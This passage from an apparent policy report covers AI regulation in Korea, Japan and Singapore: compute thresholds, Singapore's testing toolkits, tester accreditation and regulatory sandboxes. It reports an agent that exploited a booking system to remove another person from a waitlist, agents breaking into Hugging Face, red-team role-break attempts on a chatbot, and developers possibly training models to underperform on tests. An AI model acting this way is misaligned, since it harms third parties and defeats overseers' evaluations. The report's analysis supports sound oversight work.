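In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far less, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

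In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. If so, the threshold would cover the largest Claude models but miss others that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them. A criminal group doesn't need the strongest model if a slightly weaker one can find the flaw in the grid's software.

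The disclosure also showed that people outside the company had often overestimated how much compute its models used. A Korean official who relied on outside estimates could have wrongly placed several Claude models above the threshold.

Progress in training methods makes a fixed threshold less useful every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. The last figure is slightly less than the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

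Part of the change comes from the growing importance of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), warns that measures of pretraining do not capture what a model gains at this later stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan is discussing prediction error, not compute, but a regulator who applied the simple formula would miss the same gains.

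Some of the most capable models may also fall outside Article 32 because their developers haven't released them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of its best public model. Like the bank that screens loans with its own AI, a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it keeps for itself, even if training it took ten times the threshold.

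### Four ways to choose the models

Compute is one of several triggers that legislators could use.

| Trigger | Who can check it | When it can apply | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Korea, the EU and California) | The developer, or officials who can see its records or those of its data centres | Before training ends | Use more efficient methods or distil a larger model |
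| Measured capability | Testers with good access to the model | Once there is a model to test | Refuse access, or train the model to do badly on tests |
| Developer size | Officials with company accounts or user figures | Usually after the end of the financial year | Release the model through a small company |
| Capability plus domestic use (Japan's outline) | Testers for capability, and the provider for use | After enough people in the country have started using the service | Have few customers in the country, or keep the model in-house |

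Measured capability is closest to what a government wants to know. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. But choosing what to measure is difficult. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within a few years or even months. Their method combines many benchmarks into one scale, which would let a regulator compare models that were tested on different ones. A high overall score still wouldn't show whether a model could attack a power grid, so the regulator would need specific tests for the dangers it cared about.

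Kim Sung-won's bill in the National Assembly would let the state designate dangerous models, which suggests a trigger based on capability. According to 안, the bill responds to the lack of separate safety rules for high-risk models and the lack of a system for dealing with cyber threats from them. Officials could then designate a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, but they would need evidence about what it could do.

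Company size is the easiest trigger to check, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. Korea already uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies need a domestic representative, which makes sense for a paperwork rule because large companies can afford one. California combines company size with compute. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have some duties, and those that also have annual revenue above $500 million have additional ones. Small laboratories therefore avoid much of the cost of compliance, no matter how dangerous their models are.

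Japan's proposed combination would usually apply last. A provider could train a model, test it and sell it abroad for months before enough people in Japan used it to trigger the duties. A capability test alone could apply as soon as the model existed.

### The case for compute

The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that it can give earlier warning than a capability score or a count of Japanese users, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 4 × 10^19 in total. Training would reach 10^26 operations after about 29 days. A law could require the developer to notify the government before training starts and to arrange safety tests while the model is still in training.

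Compute is also measurable, so a company can tell whether its model exceeds the threshold if the law defines what to count. This helps Korean start-ups, which do not need to hire a lawyer to assess their model's effect on basic rights before they can be sure that Article 32 does not apply to them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the use of such thresholds, argues that regulators should use compute only to identify models that may be risky, then decide on safety measures after evaluations and risk assessments. It also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time. In Korea, the duty to assess a model begins only if the model both crosses the threshold and poses a serious risk, which gives up much of the early warning the threshold could provide.

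A government would also have to check the compute figure a developer reports. Korean officials cannot directly observe a data centre in Texas, and a developer that wanted to avoid Article 32 could leave part of its training out of the total. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute between different kinds of work. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators with this access could check a company's compute figures for a ministry, but the arrangement is currently voluntary.

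The Korean government can change the threshold without going back to the National Assembly, because the figure is in a decree. The decree took ten weeks from the published draft of 12 November 2025 to the president's signature on 21 January 2026, including 40 days for public comment. The power to amend the threshold by decree suits agile governance well, if officials use it. They revised the decree in July 2026, but MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes to procurement and support for AI users and start-ups, not to compute. BSA expects the group reviewing the Act to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

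A new figure is hard to choose because there are reasons to move it in either direction. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds. But Anthropic's disclosure and the gains in efficiency are reasons to lower the Korean threshold.

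Korea could lower its training-compute threshold with fewer drawbacks than most jurisdictions, because it also requires that models use the most advanced technology, which would exclude older models above the new threshold. The ministry could then presume that the remaining models posed a serious risk unless their developers showed otherwise, as the EU does. Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would have excluded Kimi K2, which was trained with less than a third of that.

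## Testing applications: Singapore's toolkits, assurance sandbox and tester accreditation

A government that regulated AI by its capabilities rather than its training compute would need people who can test it. Singapore has been building up a supply of testers since 2022. It has no general AI law, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) hopes companies will pay for tests because their customers and regulators want evidence that AI works. The industry calls this evidence "assurance", and it often comes from an independent tester. An IMDA official quoted in IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* named "a viable AI assurance market" as one of the agency's aims. So far, these testers mainly examine finished products such as chatbots rather than the underlying models.

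### From AI Verify to the Starter Kit

AI Verify, the oldest of the tools, combines a testing framework with software. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists eleven principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, maintains the toolkits with industry.

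A company using AI Verify completes process checks and technical tests. For the process checks, it answers questions and collects documents. A bank with a loan-scoring model might show who approved the model and how a refused applicant can complain. For the technical tests, the company runs software on the model. A fairness test compares results for men and women, a robustness test alters the inputs slightly to see how many decisions change, and an explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed. The company does all this on its own computers, and IMDA sets no pass mark.

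The original software suited models that sort or score things, but was of little use for testing chatbots. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and helps with red-teaming, in which testers pose as hostile users to try to make the system misbehave. A year later, IMDA extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI and mapped it to the corresponding American framework so that companies active in both countries can reuse their work, according to the foundation.

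IMDA then wrote a voluntary guide to testing whole applications, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which reflects comments from more than 60 companies. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* lists four common risks: hallucination (confident false statements), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages written to get around an application's safeguards). Moonshot can run the kit's tests on a bare model as well as on an application, but in both cases the tests check for everyday faults.

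### The pilot and the assurance sandbox

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for external users, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. It suspends no rules, unlike a regulatory sandbox. The foundation tries to match deployers with testers, who then have up to three months to run the tests, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox covers applications that are in use or intended for use, but not their underlying models.

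Under IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), only the deployer and the tester see the test results, unless one of them asks to share them. Participants publish their methods and difficulties, but not their scores. Regulators may observe, though a participant can refuse. IMDA also planned to pay part of the testers' fees, with a preference for tests carried out in Singapore.

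These terms make it easy to join, because a hospital does not trigger an investigation by finding a fault. They also mean the government learns a lot about how companies test their applications, but much less about how often those applications fail.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 "geographies", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The total appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The 2026 cases include a hiring agent, a legal search engine and a chatbot that gives emotional support to children.

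### How a hospital tested its report summariser

Changi General Hospital joined the pilot with an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to extract facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return based on American guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary. If the application missed a large polyp, it could recommend a follow-up years too late.

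The hospital therefore chose two risks to test: wrong facts and recommendations that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted the ready-made accuracy score it had been using. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe built a replacement. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports with correct answers from medical experts, and changed its prompt so that the application listed eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe's scripts then checked four things:

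- whether the eight facts matched the experts' answers
- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
- whether the facts were consistent with one another, since a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) should not give a size for the largest one
- whether the recommendation followed from the facts, according to a version of the guidelines that SoftServe had written as computer code

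The team planned to check the experts' own answers for consistency as well, but did not do so during the pilot.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but disclosed that the application sometimes reached the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. A tester who compared only the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same misreading could harm another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once.

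SoftServe and the hospital suggested attaching a confidence score and the original wording to each fact, so that a doctor could quickly check the doubtful ones. They do not say whether the hospital did this. The work took about 30 hours, and they concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, which the statistics support. An application that gets 3% of cases wrong still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random cases without a mistake (0.97^100). With 1,000 cases, an application would need an error rate of about 0.3% or less to have at least that chance.

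In a later case, the testing firm Knovel Engineering tested a voice chatbot before and after repairs. The chatbot plays a patient so that students at Nanyang Technological University's medical school can practise taking a history. Knovel tried to make it drop the role, for instance by announcing that the simulation was over or by posing as a member of the quality-assurance team. After the school made fixes, Knovel repeated these tests and its others. The chatbot resisted such tricks better, but the other tests showed that its handling of English and Chinese had become less stable, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

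The French firm PRISM Eval ran a much larger test on AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, sending it about 27,000 hostile prompts on six subjects, including violence and illegal activities. An automated judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted scores of 3 or more as failures. But the industry has no accepted threshold for calling such a chatbot "sufficiently robust", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), so the airport had to interpret the results by its own expectations.

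Other pilot participants had similar difficulties. They rarely found a standard benchmark that fitted their application, and most had to create their own test data. They often used language models to judge the answers because people could not read them all, but they first had to check the models' judgements against people's. The organisers also recommend inspecting an application's intermediate steps, as SoftServe did with the eight facts.

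### Who checks the testers?

Companies had trouble telling good outside testers from bad ones because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026). On 18 May 2026, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme to solve this problem. The foundation named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026). All five had tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox.

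According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation assesses firms by comparing the testing services they claim to offer with guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also examines each firm's track record, finances and capacity, and wants a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, pointed out in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that accreditation covers specific competencies and not every kind of AI system. It also does not guarantee that an application which passed an accredited firm's tests is safe, especially if the deployer has changed the application since.

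The company that needs the test still chooses the tester and often pays for the test. A tester who hopes to be hired again has a reason to pick easy tests or play down failures. The sandbox gives testers another incentive to please the company, because they can use it to find customers, and some have worked for free the first time.

Singapore has done more to ensure that testers are competent than to ensure that they are independent of their clients. At a conference in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove their independence, but the published criteria do not include independence from the client. Shared methods help somewhat, since a tester who follows the Starter Kit has less freedom to choose easy questions. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore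 says should make results easier to reproduce and compare. A second firm could then repeat the first firm's tests, but only with the client's permission.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a stronger remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. IMDA could similarly assign testers in the sandbox, where the foundation already makes introductions, and pay them from a common fund.

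### Guidance for AI agents

Chee describes an incident in which an AI agent in Australia was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had booked the class might have recorded a success.

IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia (2026), the framework asks companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide which steps need a person's approval, apply technical controls such as tests and lists of permitted services, and inform and train users. An approval step might have stopped the gym agent from changing another person's booking, if the agent had disclosed what it was about to do.

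The framework is voluntary, and IMDA calls it a "living document", Computer Weekly reports. In May the agency added best practices and case studies from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent. This is agile governance at a good pace, but companies are more likely to volunteer successes than failures, so a guide expanded with their case studies may leave out the most useful lessons.

A second Starter Kit, for testing agents, followed on 14 October. Testers identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting after deployment. They check the logs to see which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

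### Sector rules with more force

The toolkits are voluntary, but a bank also has to satisfy the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the draft, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the testing, monitoring and human oversight of the system had to be. The board and senior managers would be responsible for all of this. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issued the final version.

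MAS guidelines are soft law too, but MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk. A bank that had never tested its loan model would therefore have to explain why to MAS, which grants its licence. The draft guidelines also cover AI from outside suppliers, so a large bank might ask an American developer for test results. The bank would probably ask whether the model gives reliable answers about loans, and would have little reason to ask whether it can attack a power grid.

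Health care also has a mix of guidelines and binding rules. The health ministry's guidelines, updated in March 2026, clarify what developers, hospitals and clinicians are each responsible for (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore updates guidelines on AI in healthcare to tighten governance*). Software that counts as a medical device must also meet the Health Sciences Authority's binding requirements. In every sector, the Personal Data Protection Act allows fines of up to S$1 million or, for larger organisations, 10% of annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher. A company that tests its chatbot for data leaks therefore also reduces its risk of legal penalties.

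### A safe chatbot on a dangerous model

The pilot's organisers chose to test applications because they thought too much existing work focused on the safety of the underlying models. Hospitals and banks also suffer failures that arise when a model is combined with their own data and software. An airport chatbot will still send travellers to the wrong gate if its flight data is out of date, even if its model is excellent. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a public health chatbot, likewise reports that testing an application differs significantly from testing a model.

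The difference also limits what testers can learn about a model from an application test. Suppose an electricity company wants a chatbot that answers questions about bills. An accredited tester asks it 1,000 questions, and it answers them all correctly. The chatbot reveals no customer's data and refuses to explain how to shut down a substation. The company reasonably decides to launch it.

But the refusal may come from a filter that blocks every question unrelated to bills. Criminals who want to attack the power grid could bypass the company's chatbot by buying access to the same model from its developer or, if its weights are open, by downloading it and removing its safeguards. The tester's report on the chatbot would still be accurate even if the model helped them plan the attack.

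| | Application testing | Model evaluation for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The product, with its filters, instructions and data | The model, ideally also without its safeguards |
| What the tester wants to know | How often the product fails in its intended use | How much harm the model could help someone do |
| Typical tasks | Customers' questions and some hostile prompts | Finding and exploiting flaws in industrial software |
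| Who can give access | The deployer | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Response to a bad result | Correct the prompt, filter or data | Add safeguards, restrict access or delay release |

Rare results also matter differently in the two kinds of test. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about a bill once in 1,000 answers, the company can apologise and correct the bill, but if a model produces working attack code once in 1,000 attempts, the criminals can keep trying until they get it. An evaluator therefore has to look for the model's best performance, with good tools and plenty of computing time, while for an application tester the average is often enough.

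### What could help with dangerous abilities

Singapore's accreditation programme recognises firms for particular kinds of test, so the foundation could add tests of cyberattack abilities without redesigning the whole scheme. It would need stricter criteria for this work, requiring firms to store attack code securely, employ people who understand industrial control systems, and have no other business with the developer. At least one accredited firm, Resaro, has relevant experience. Its *Grounding Legal Research* mentions the firm's work for defence and critical-infrastructure organisations. But accreditation gives a firm no right to examine a model in California. The developer would have to invite it, perhaps to satisfy the White House task force's demand for outside safety auditors.

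Some of these methods would also work well for testing frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were trying to complete a task they had been given, so an evaluator would have needed to read the logs to see what was wrong. Calibrating automated judges against people and repeating every test after a fix would be just as useful as they are for applications. The Starter Kit's questions about false statements and leaked data would not show whether a model could plan an attack, so evaluators would have to write harder tasks to test that.

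The sandbox's confidentiality terms would be a problem if a tester working on a bank's chatbot discovered that the underlying model could write effective attack code. By default, the finding would stay with the bank and the tester, neither of whom can fix the model. IMDA could make an exception requiring testers to report such findings in confidence to Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The exception would do participants little harm, since the reports would concern the developer's model and not their own mistakes.

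On 14 October IMDA announced a Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. They will exchange intelligence on new attack techniques, seek ways to strengthen critical systems, and publish guidelines in the first half of 2027, AsiaOne reports. The taskforce serves the communications and media sector, so a power company would need another channel for warnings about an attack on the grid.

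## Regulatory sandboxes: permission to try what the rules forbid

A regulatory sandbox is usually a limited trial in which a company may do what existing rules forbid or leave unclear, under official supervision. Singapore's assurance sandbox is an exception because it suspends no rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who borrowed it from clinical trials. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016.

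Governments now use the word "sandbox" for three arrangements. The best known is a temporary exemption from a rule, which is how ANZSOG's *Designing regulatory sandboxes* (2025) defines the term. For example, a city might let a delivery company run robots on pavements where the law bans motor vehicles. In other schemes, officials confirm in writing whether a rule applies to a company's plan, without suspending any rules.

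In other sandboxes, the company tests under supervision and gets advice but has to obey every rule. The EU's AI sandboxes work this way, although companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Some privacy regulators also offer only advice, because data protection law may not let them grant exemptions.

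### Japan: trials planned around the law

Japan opened its sandbox in 2018 and made it permanent in 2021 through the Act on Strengthening Industrial Competitiveness. Companies from any country and industry can apply. The Cabinet Secretariat first helps a company plan the trial, including where and when it will run, who will take part and how they will consent. The company then applies to the minister responsible for the rule, who consults an evaluation committee before approving the plan. Most trials last three to six months. Afterwards, the ministry is supposed to relax or remove rules that the results show to be unnecessary.

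The trials rarely involve anything the rules forbid. Riding an electric scooter on a public road without a licence was illegal, so one company tested its scooters on a university campus, which did not count as a public road. Ministers can grant special exemptions, but these take longer to prepare. The official list of the 33 plans approved by March 2025 marks only one, a mutual insurance scheme, as having used an exemption.

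The 33 plans involved 152 businesses, but 113 of these were property companies in a single trial of electronic documents. No plan has AI in its title, though one put robots in an unstaffed café. The scheme is small but has a good record of changing rules. Ikeda, Tanabe and colleagues, who reviewed its first five years, list revisions to four laws, covering road traffic, property sales, leases and industrial competitiveness.

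Companies use confirmation much more than the sandbox. By March 2026, METI had handled 302 replies under Japan's older "grey zone" scheme and 21 sandbox plans. It had approved no sandbox plan in the previous twelve months. One company wanted to sell a program that identifies a cyberattacker's internet address. It asked how the law against unauthorised access applied and got an answer in three weeks. Others wait much longer. Of 125 preliminary consultations that METI accepted in fiscal 2024, 26 had been with the relevant regulator for more than six months.

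In 2026 the government set out to reform rules that block AI across whole industries. The cabinet's July plan would clarify how companies can test walking robots on pavements, create a certification scheme for advanced driver-assistance cars, and set up a system for investigating the causes of self-driving accidents. It also calls for earlier trials and deadlines for rule changes (Cabinet Office, *規制改革実施計画（令和８年７月21日閣議決定）概要*, 2026). In November the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing barriers to AI and autonomous driving. It aims to make recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

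A separate panel met on 24 November to discuss work that the law reserves for qualified people. For example, two doctors must read each image from public health screening, and the government is considering whether one doctor using AI would be enough. The panel's draft principles favour using AI wherever tests confirm that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person, 日本時事新聞 reports. The panel is also examining who pays when an AI shopping agent with a limit of 20,000 yen orders earphones for 50,000 yen.

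### South Korea: many exemptions, slower reform

South Korea's sandboxes date from 2019 and are far larger. In the information and communications technology (ICT) sandbox, a company can ask for quick confirmation of whether a rule applies, a temporary permit if the law has no suitable standard for its product, or a trial exemption if a rule blocks it. The government had approved more than 1,000 projects across all its sandboxes by July 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases*. Of the 518 approvals that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry had supported by May 2025, 88% were trial exemptions.

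Officials must answer a formal ICT application within 30 days, but preliminary talks can take far longer. *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026) describes a start-up that applied in May 2026 and was still waiting four months later for ministries to decide whether its robot was a medical or welfare device. Applications to the ICT sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025. The ministry approved 45 projects in 2025, but only eight in the first seven months of 2026.

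Under rules from 2021, an exemption lasts two years and the company can extend it once. If the trial has proved safe and the ministry has begun to change the law, the company can then get a temporary permit that lasts until the change is complete (Asia Business Daily's *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced*). The government has planned longer periods and faster reviews from 2026.

In April 2020, 15 months after the scheme began, the government had finished changing the rules for nine of 227 approved projects and was preparing changes for another 64, according to Asia Business Daily's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions*. Some later trials also ended in rule changes. Since 20 April 2026, for example, financial companies have been able to use cloud software on their internal networks for office work without applying to the sandbox.

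The law does not require ministries to finish reforming a rule before the exemption from it runs out. Yun reports that home-sharing businesses still depend on exemptions, and that officials keep approving near-copies of earlier projects. In August the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, promised to make revising the rules mandatory and to open a single support centre, because companies face eight sandboxes under six ministries.

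The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, has used the ICT sandbox to let companies train AI on raw street video. Blurring the faces and number plates in such footage can remove useful clues, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. In 2024 four companies, including Kakao Mobility and the delivery company Woowa Brothers, received exemptions. In January 2026 the commission announced that companies would be able to decide, on their own responsibility, where they needed raw video (Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Holds Regulatory Rationalization Meeting with Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (2026)). The commission also offers advance reviews of data plans and no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to penalise specified conduct. A general exemption for AI development was still in preparation in May.

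### Singapore: nineteen financial firms and a shuttle service

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened its financial sandbox in 2016. A company proposes a service, the rules it wants relaxed, and limits on customers and duration. MAS adds safeguards to contain a failure. An express version, launched in 2019 for some low-risk activities, has preset limits, and MAS aims to decide on applications within 21 days.

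By October 2025 MAS had accepted 19 firms into its sandbox, and 15 of them had left with full licences, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* (2025). The median wait for a decision was about three months. MAS turned some applicants away because existing rules already allowed what they wanted to do. The reply gives no figure for trials that led to a rule change, and leaving with a full licence suggests that a firm adapted to the rules at least as much as MAS adapted the rules to suit it.

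Self-driving vehicles have had their own trial rules since 2017. The Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes the route for a vehicle that has already provided a similar service for at least a year:

1. The company proposes an exact trial area and applies to the authority.
2. The vehicle performs basic manoeuvres on a closed test circuit.
3. The company demonstrates the vehicle on site, and the authority reviews its procedures and its ability to control vehicles remotely.
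4. The vehicle drives its approved route with an operator on board, while the authority assesses the data.
5. If the results are good enough, the vehicle may run without the operator.

The company must also insure against injury and damage, and fit a black box that investigators can use after an accident.

In Punggol, a housing district in the north-east, Grab and the transport company ComfortDelGro have taken five- to eight-seat shuttles through these stages on three fixed routes. They mapped the roads, then carried invited residents and later the general public. By January 2026 the shuttles on one route had driven more than 10,000 km without incident (Mothership, 2026). About 740 people had tried the service before it opened to the public on 1 April, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Punggol autonomous shuttle service to commence passenger services in April 2026*. ComfortDelGro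 opened its own rides to the public on 22 June. In July, Grab announced an on-demand service that would charge commercial fares from the last quarter of the year.

On 5 November a Grab shuttle failed to give way to a woman and a child at a pedestrian crossing. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026) reports that Grab was reviewing the incident the next day.

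The clean record in January was weaker evidence than it sounded. A shuttle that made such a mistake once every 5,000 km on average would still have about a 14% chance (e^−2) of driving 10,000 km without one. But the trial's limits help contain the risk, because there are few shuttles, the authority receives their data, and Grab can correct the software or take the vehicles off the road. These limits protect passengers better than pedestrians, who did not agree to take part.

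### Faster to market, but safer?

Research on sandboxes deals much more with money than with safety. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a study of the British scheme, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering than firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. It attributes the gains partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty. Ahern notes that policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition. Sandboxes also take a lot of officials' time for each company they help.

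The Korean figures are similar. According to Asia Business Daily's *Regulatory Exemptions Boost Company Sales by KRW 1.9 Billion*, the chamber of commerce credits its 518 approvals with 6,900 jobs and 980 billion won in extra sales. The article does not compare the companies with similar ones outside the sandbox, which might also have grown, and it gives no figures for injuries, data leaks or complaints.

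Allen (2025) concludes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that the evidence suggests sandboxes benefit participating technology firms but does not show whether they benefit anyone else. The case that sandboxes speed up market entry is currently much stronger than the case that they make products safer. They could still improve safety, since a regulator that watches a shuttle for months may write better rules for the next one. To find out, researchers would need to compare accident rates for products that went through a sandbox with rates for similar products that did not.

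### Why limits on a trial do not contain a frontier model

A sandbox limits the harm from a mistake by restricting users, place and time. These restrictions suit a shuttle, which can only hit people on its route, much better than a general-purpose model.

| Limit | Shuttle in Punggol | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Fewer riders mean fewer trips and fewer possible accidents. | One user may be enough to attack a power grid. |
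| Place | The vehicle stays on its approved route. | A user in Singapore can direct an attack at a substation in Korea. |
| Time | The company parks the vehicle when the permit ends. | Downloaded or stolen copies keep running. |

Limiting the number of users still has some value. If one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack a grid, a trial with 740 randomly chosen users has about a 0.7% chance of including such a person, while a service with a million users almost certainly has at least one. Vetting the users would lower the risk further. But a small trial does not make the model less capable, and it offers little protection if the model gets out. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had no customers at the time.

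A sandbox also gives officials little leverage over a frontier developer. A shuttle company accepts tests, insurance and a data recorder because it cannot drive on public roads without permission. Japan, Singapore and South Korea do not require a licence before a company releases a general-purpose model, so they have no ban to exempt a developer from. They would first have to forbid the release of certain models without approval. A sandbox could then be one way to earn that approval, but most of the leverage would come from the ban.

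### Trials of defensive AI

Sandboxes are more promising for organisations that want to use frontier models to defend themselves. Korean financial companies must keep their internal systems separate from outside networks. The rule makes it harder for attackers to get in, but it also prevents the companies from using cloud-based AI to look for weaknesses.

In May 2026, Korea's financial regulator, worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, offered one-year no-action letters on its network separation rules to companies that wanted to use advanced AI for security, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026). Only 49 large companies could apply for the first round, and experts screened their security skills. Those selected had to replace network separation with other protections and report what they learned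 to the government.

Ten companies took part in the first round. An interim review found that the AI could search up to tens of millions of lines of code within hours, and that it found weaknesses equally well for experienced and inexperienced users. The weaknesses were unlikely to cause immediate incidents because the companies had other defences. For the second round, in September, the commission widened eligibility to 75 companies and planned to choose up to 15 (Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026)). The commission will share the main findings with the sector after the first trial ends, and is considering a permanent change to the rule.

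An electricity company could do something similar. It might give a frontier model a copy of its control software with no connection to the live grid, have engineers check each proposed repair, and install the repairs at one substation before the others. Here the limits on place and time do contain the main risk, that a bad repair cuts off customers, because engineers can undo it far more easily at one substation than across a region.

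The electricity company might find the flaws before criminals did, though the trial would not stop criminals from using the same model. The trial would also produce a list of unrepaired flaws in a power grid, which would be very useful to an attacker and easier to steal if a copy remained on the AI provider's servers. The regulator could therefore require, as a condition of the exemption, that the provider delete the data and the electricity company repair serious flaws by a deadline.

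## State capacity to evaluate models: the three AI safety institutes

Japan, Singapore and South Korea each set up an AI safety institute in 2024, partly to answer questions that companies' own tests may not cover. An electricity company can test which flaws a frontier model finds in its control software, but a government also needs to know what the model could do for criminals and whether the next version will be more dangerous. All three institutes are small, and none has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

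### Founding, staff and money

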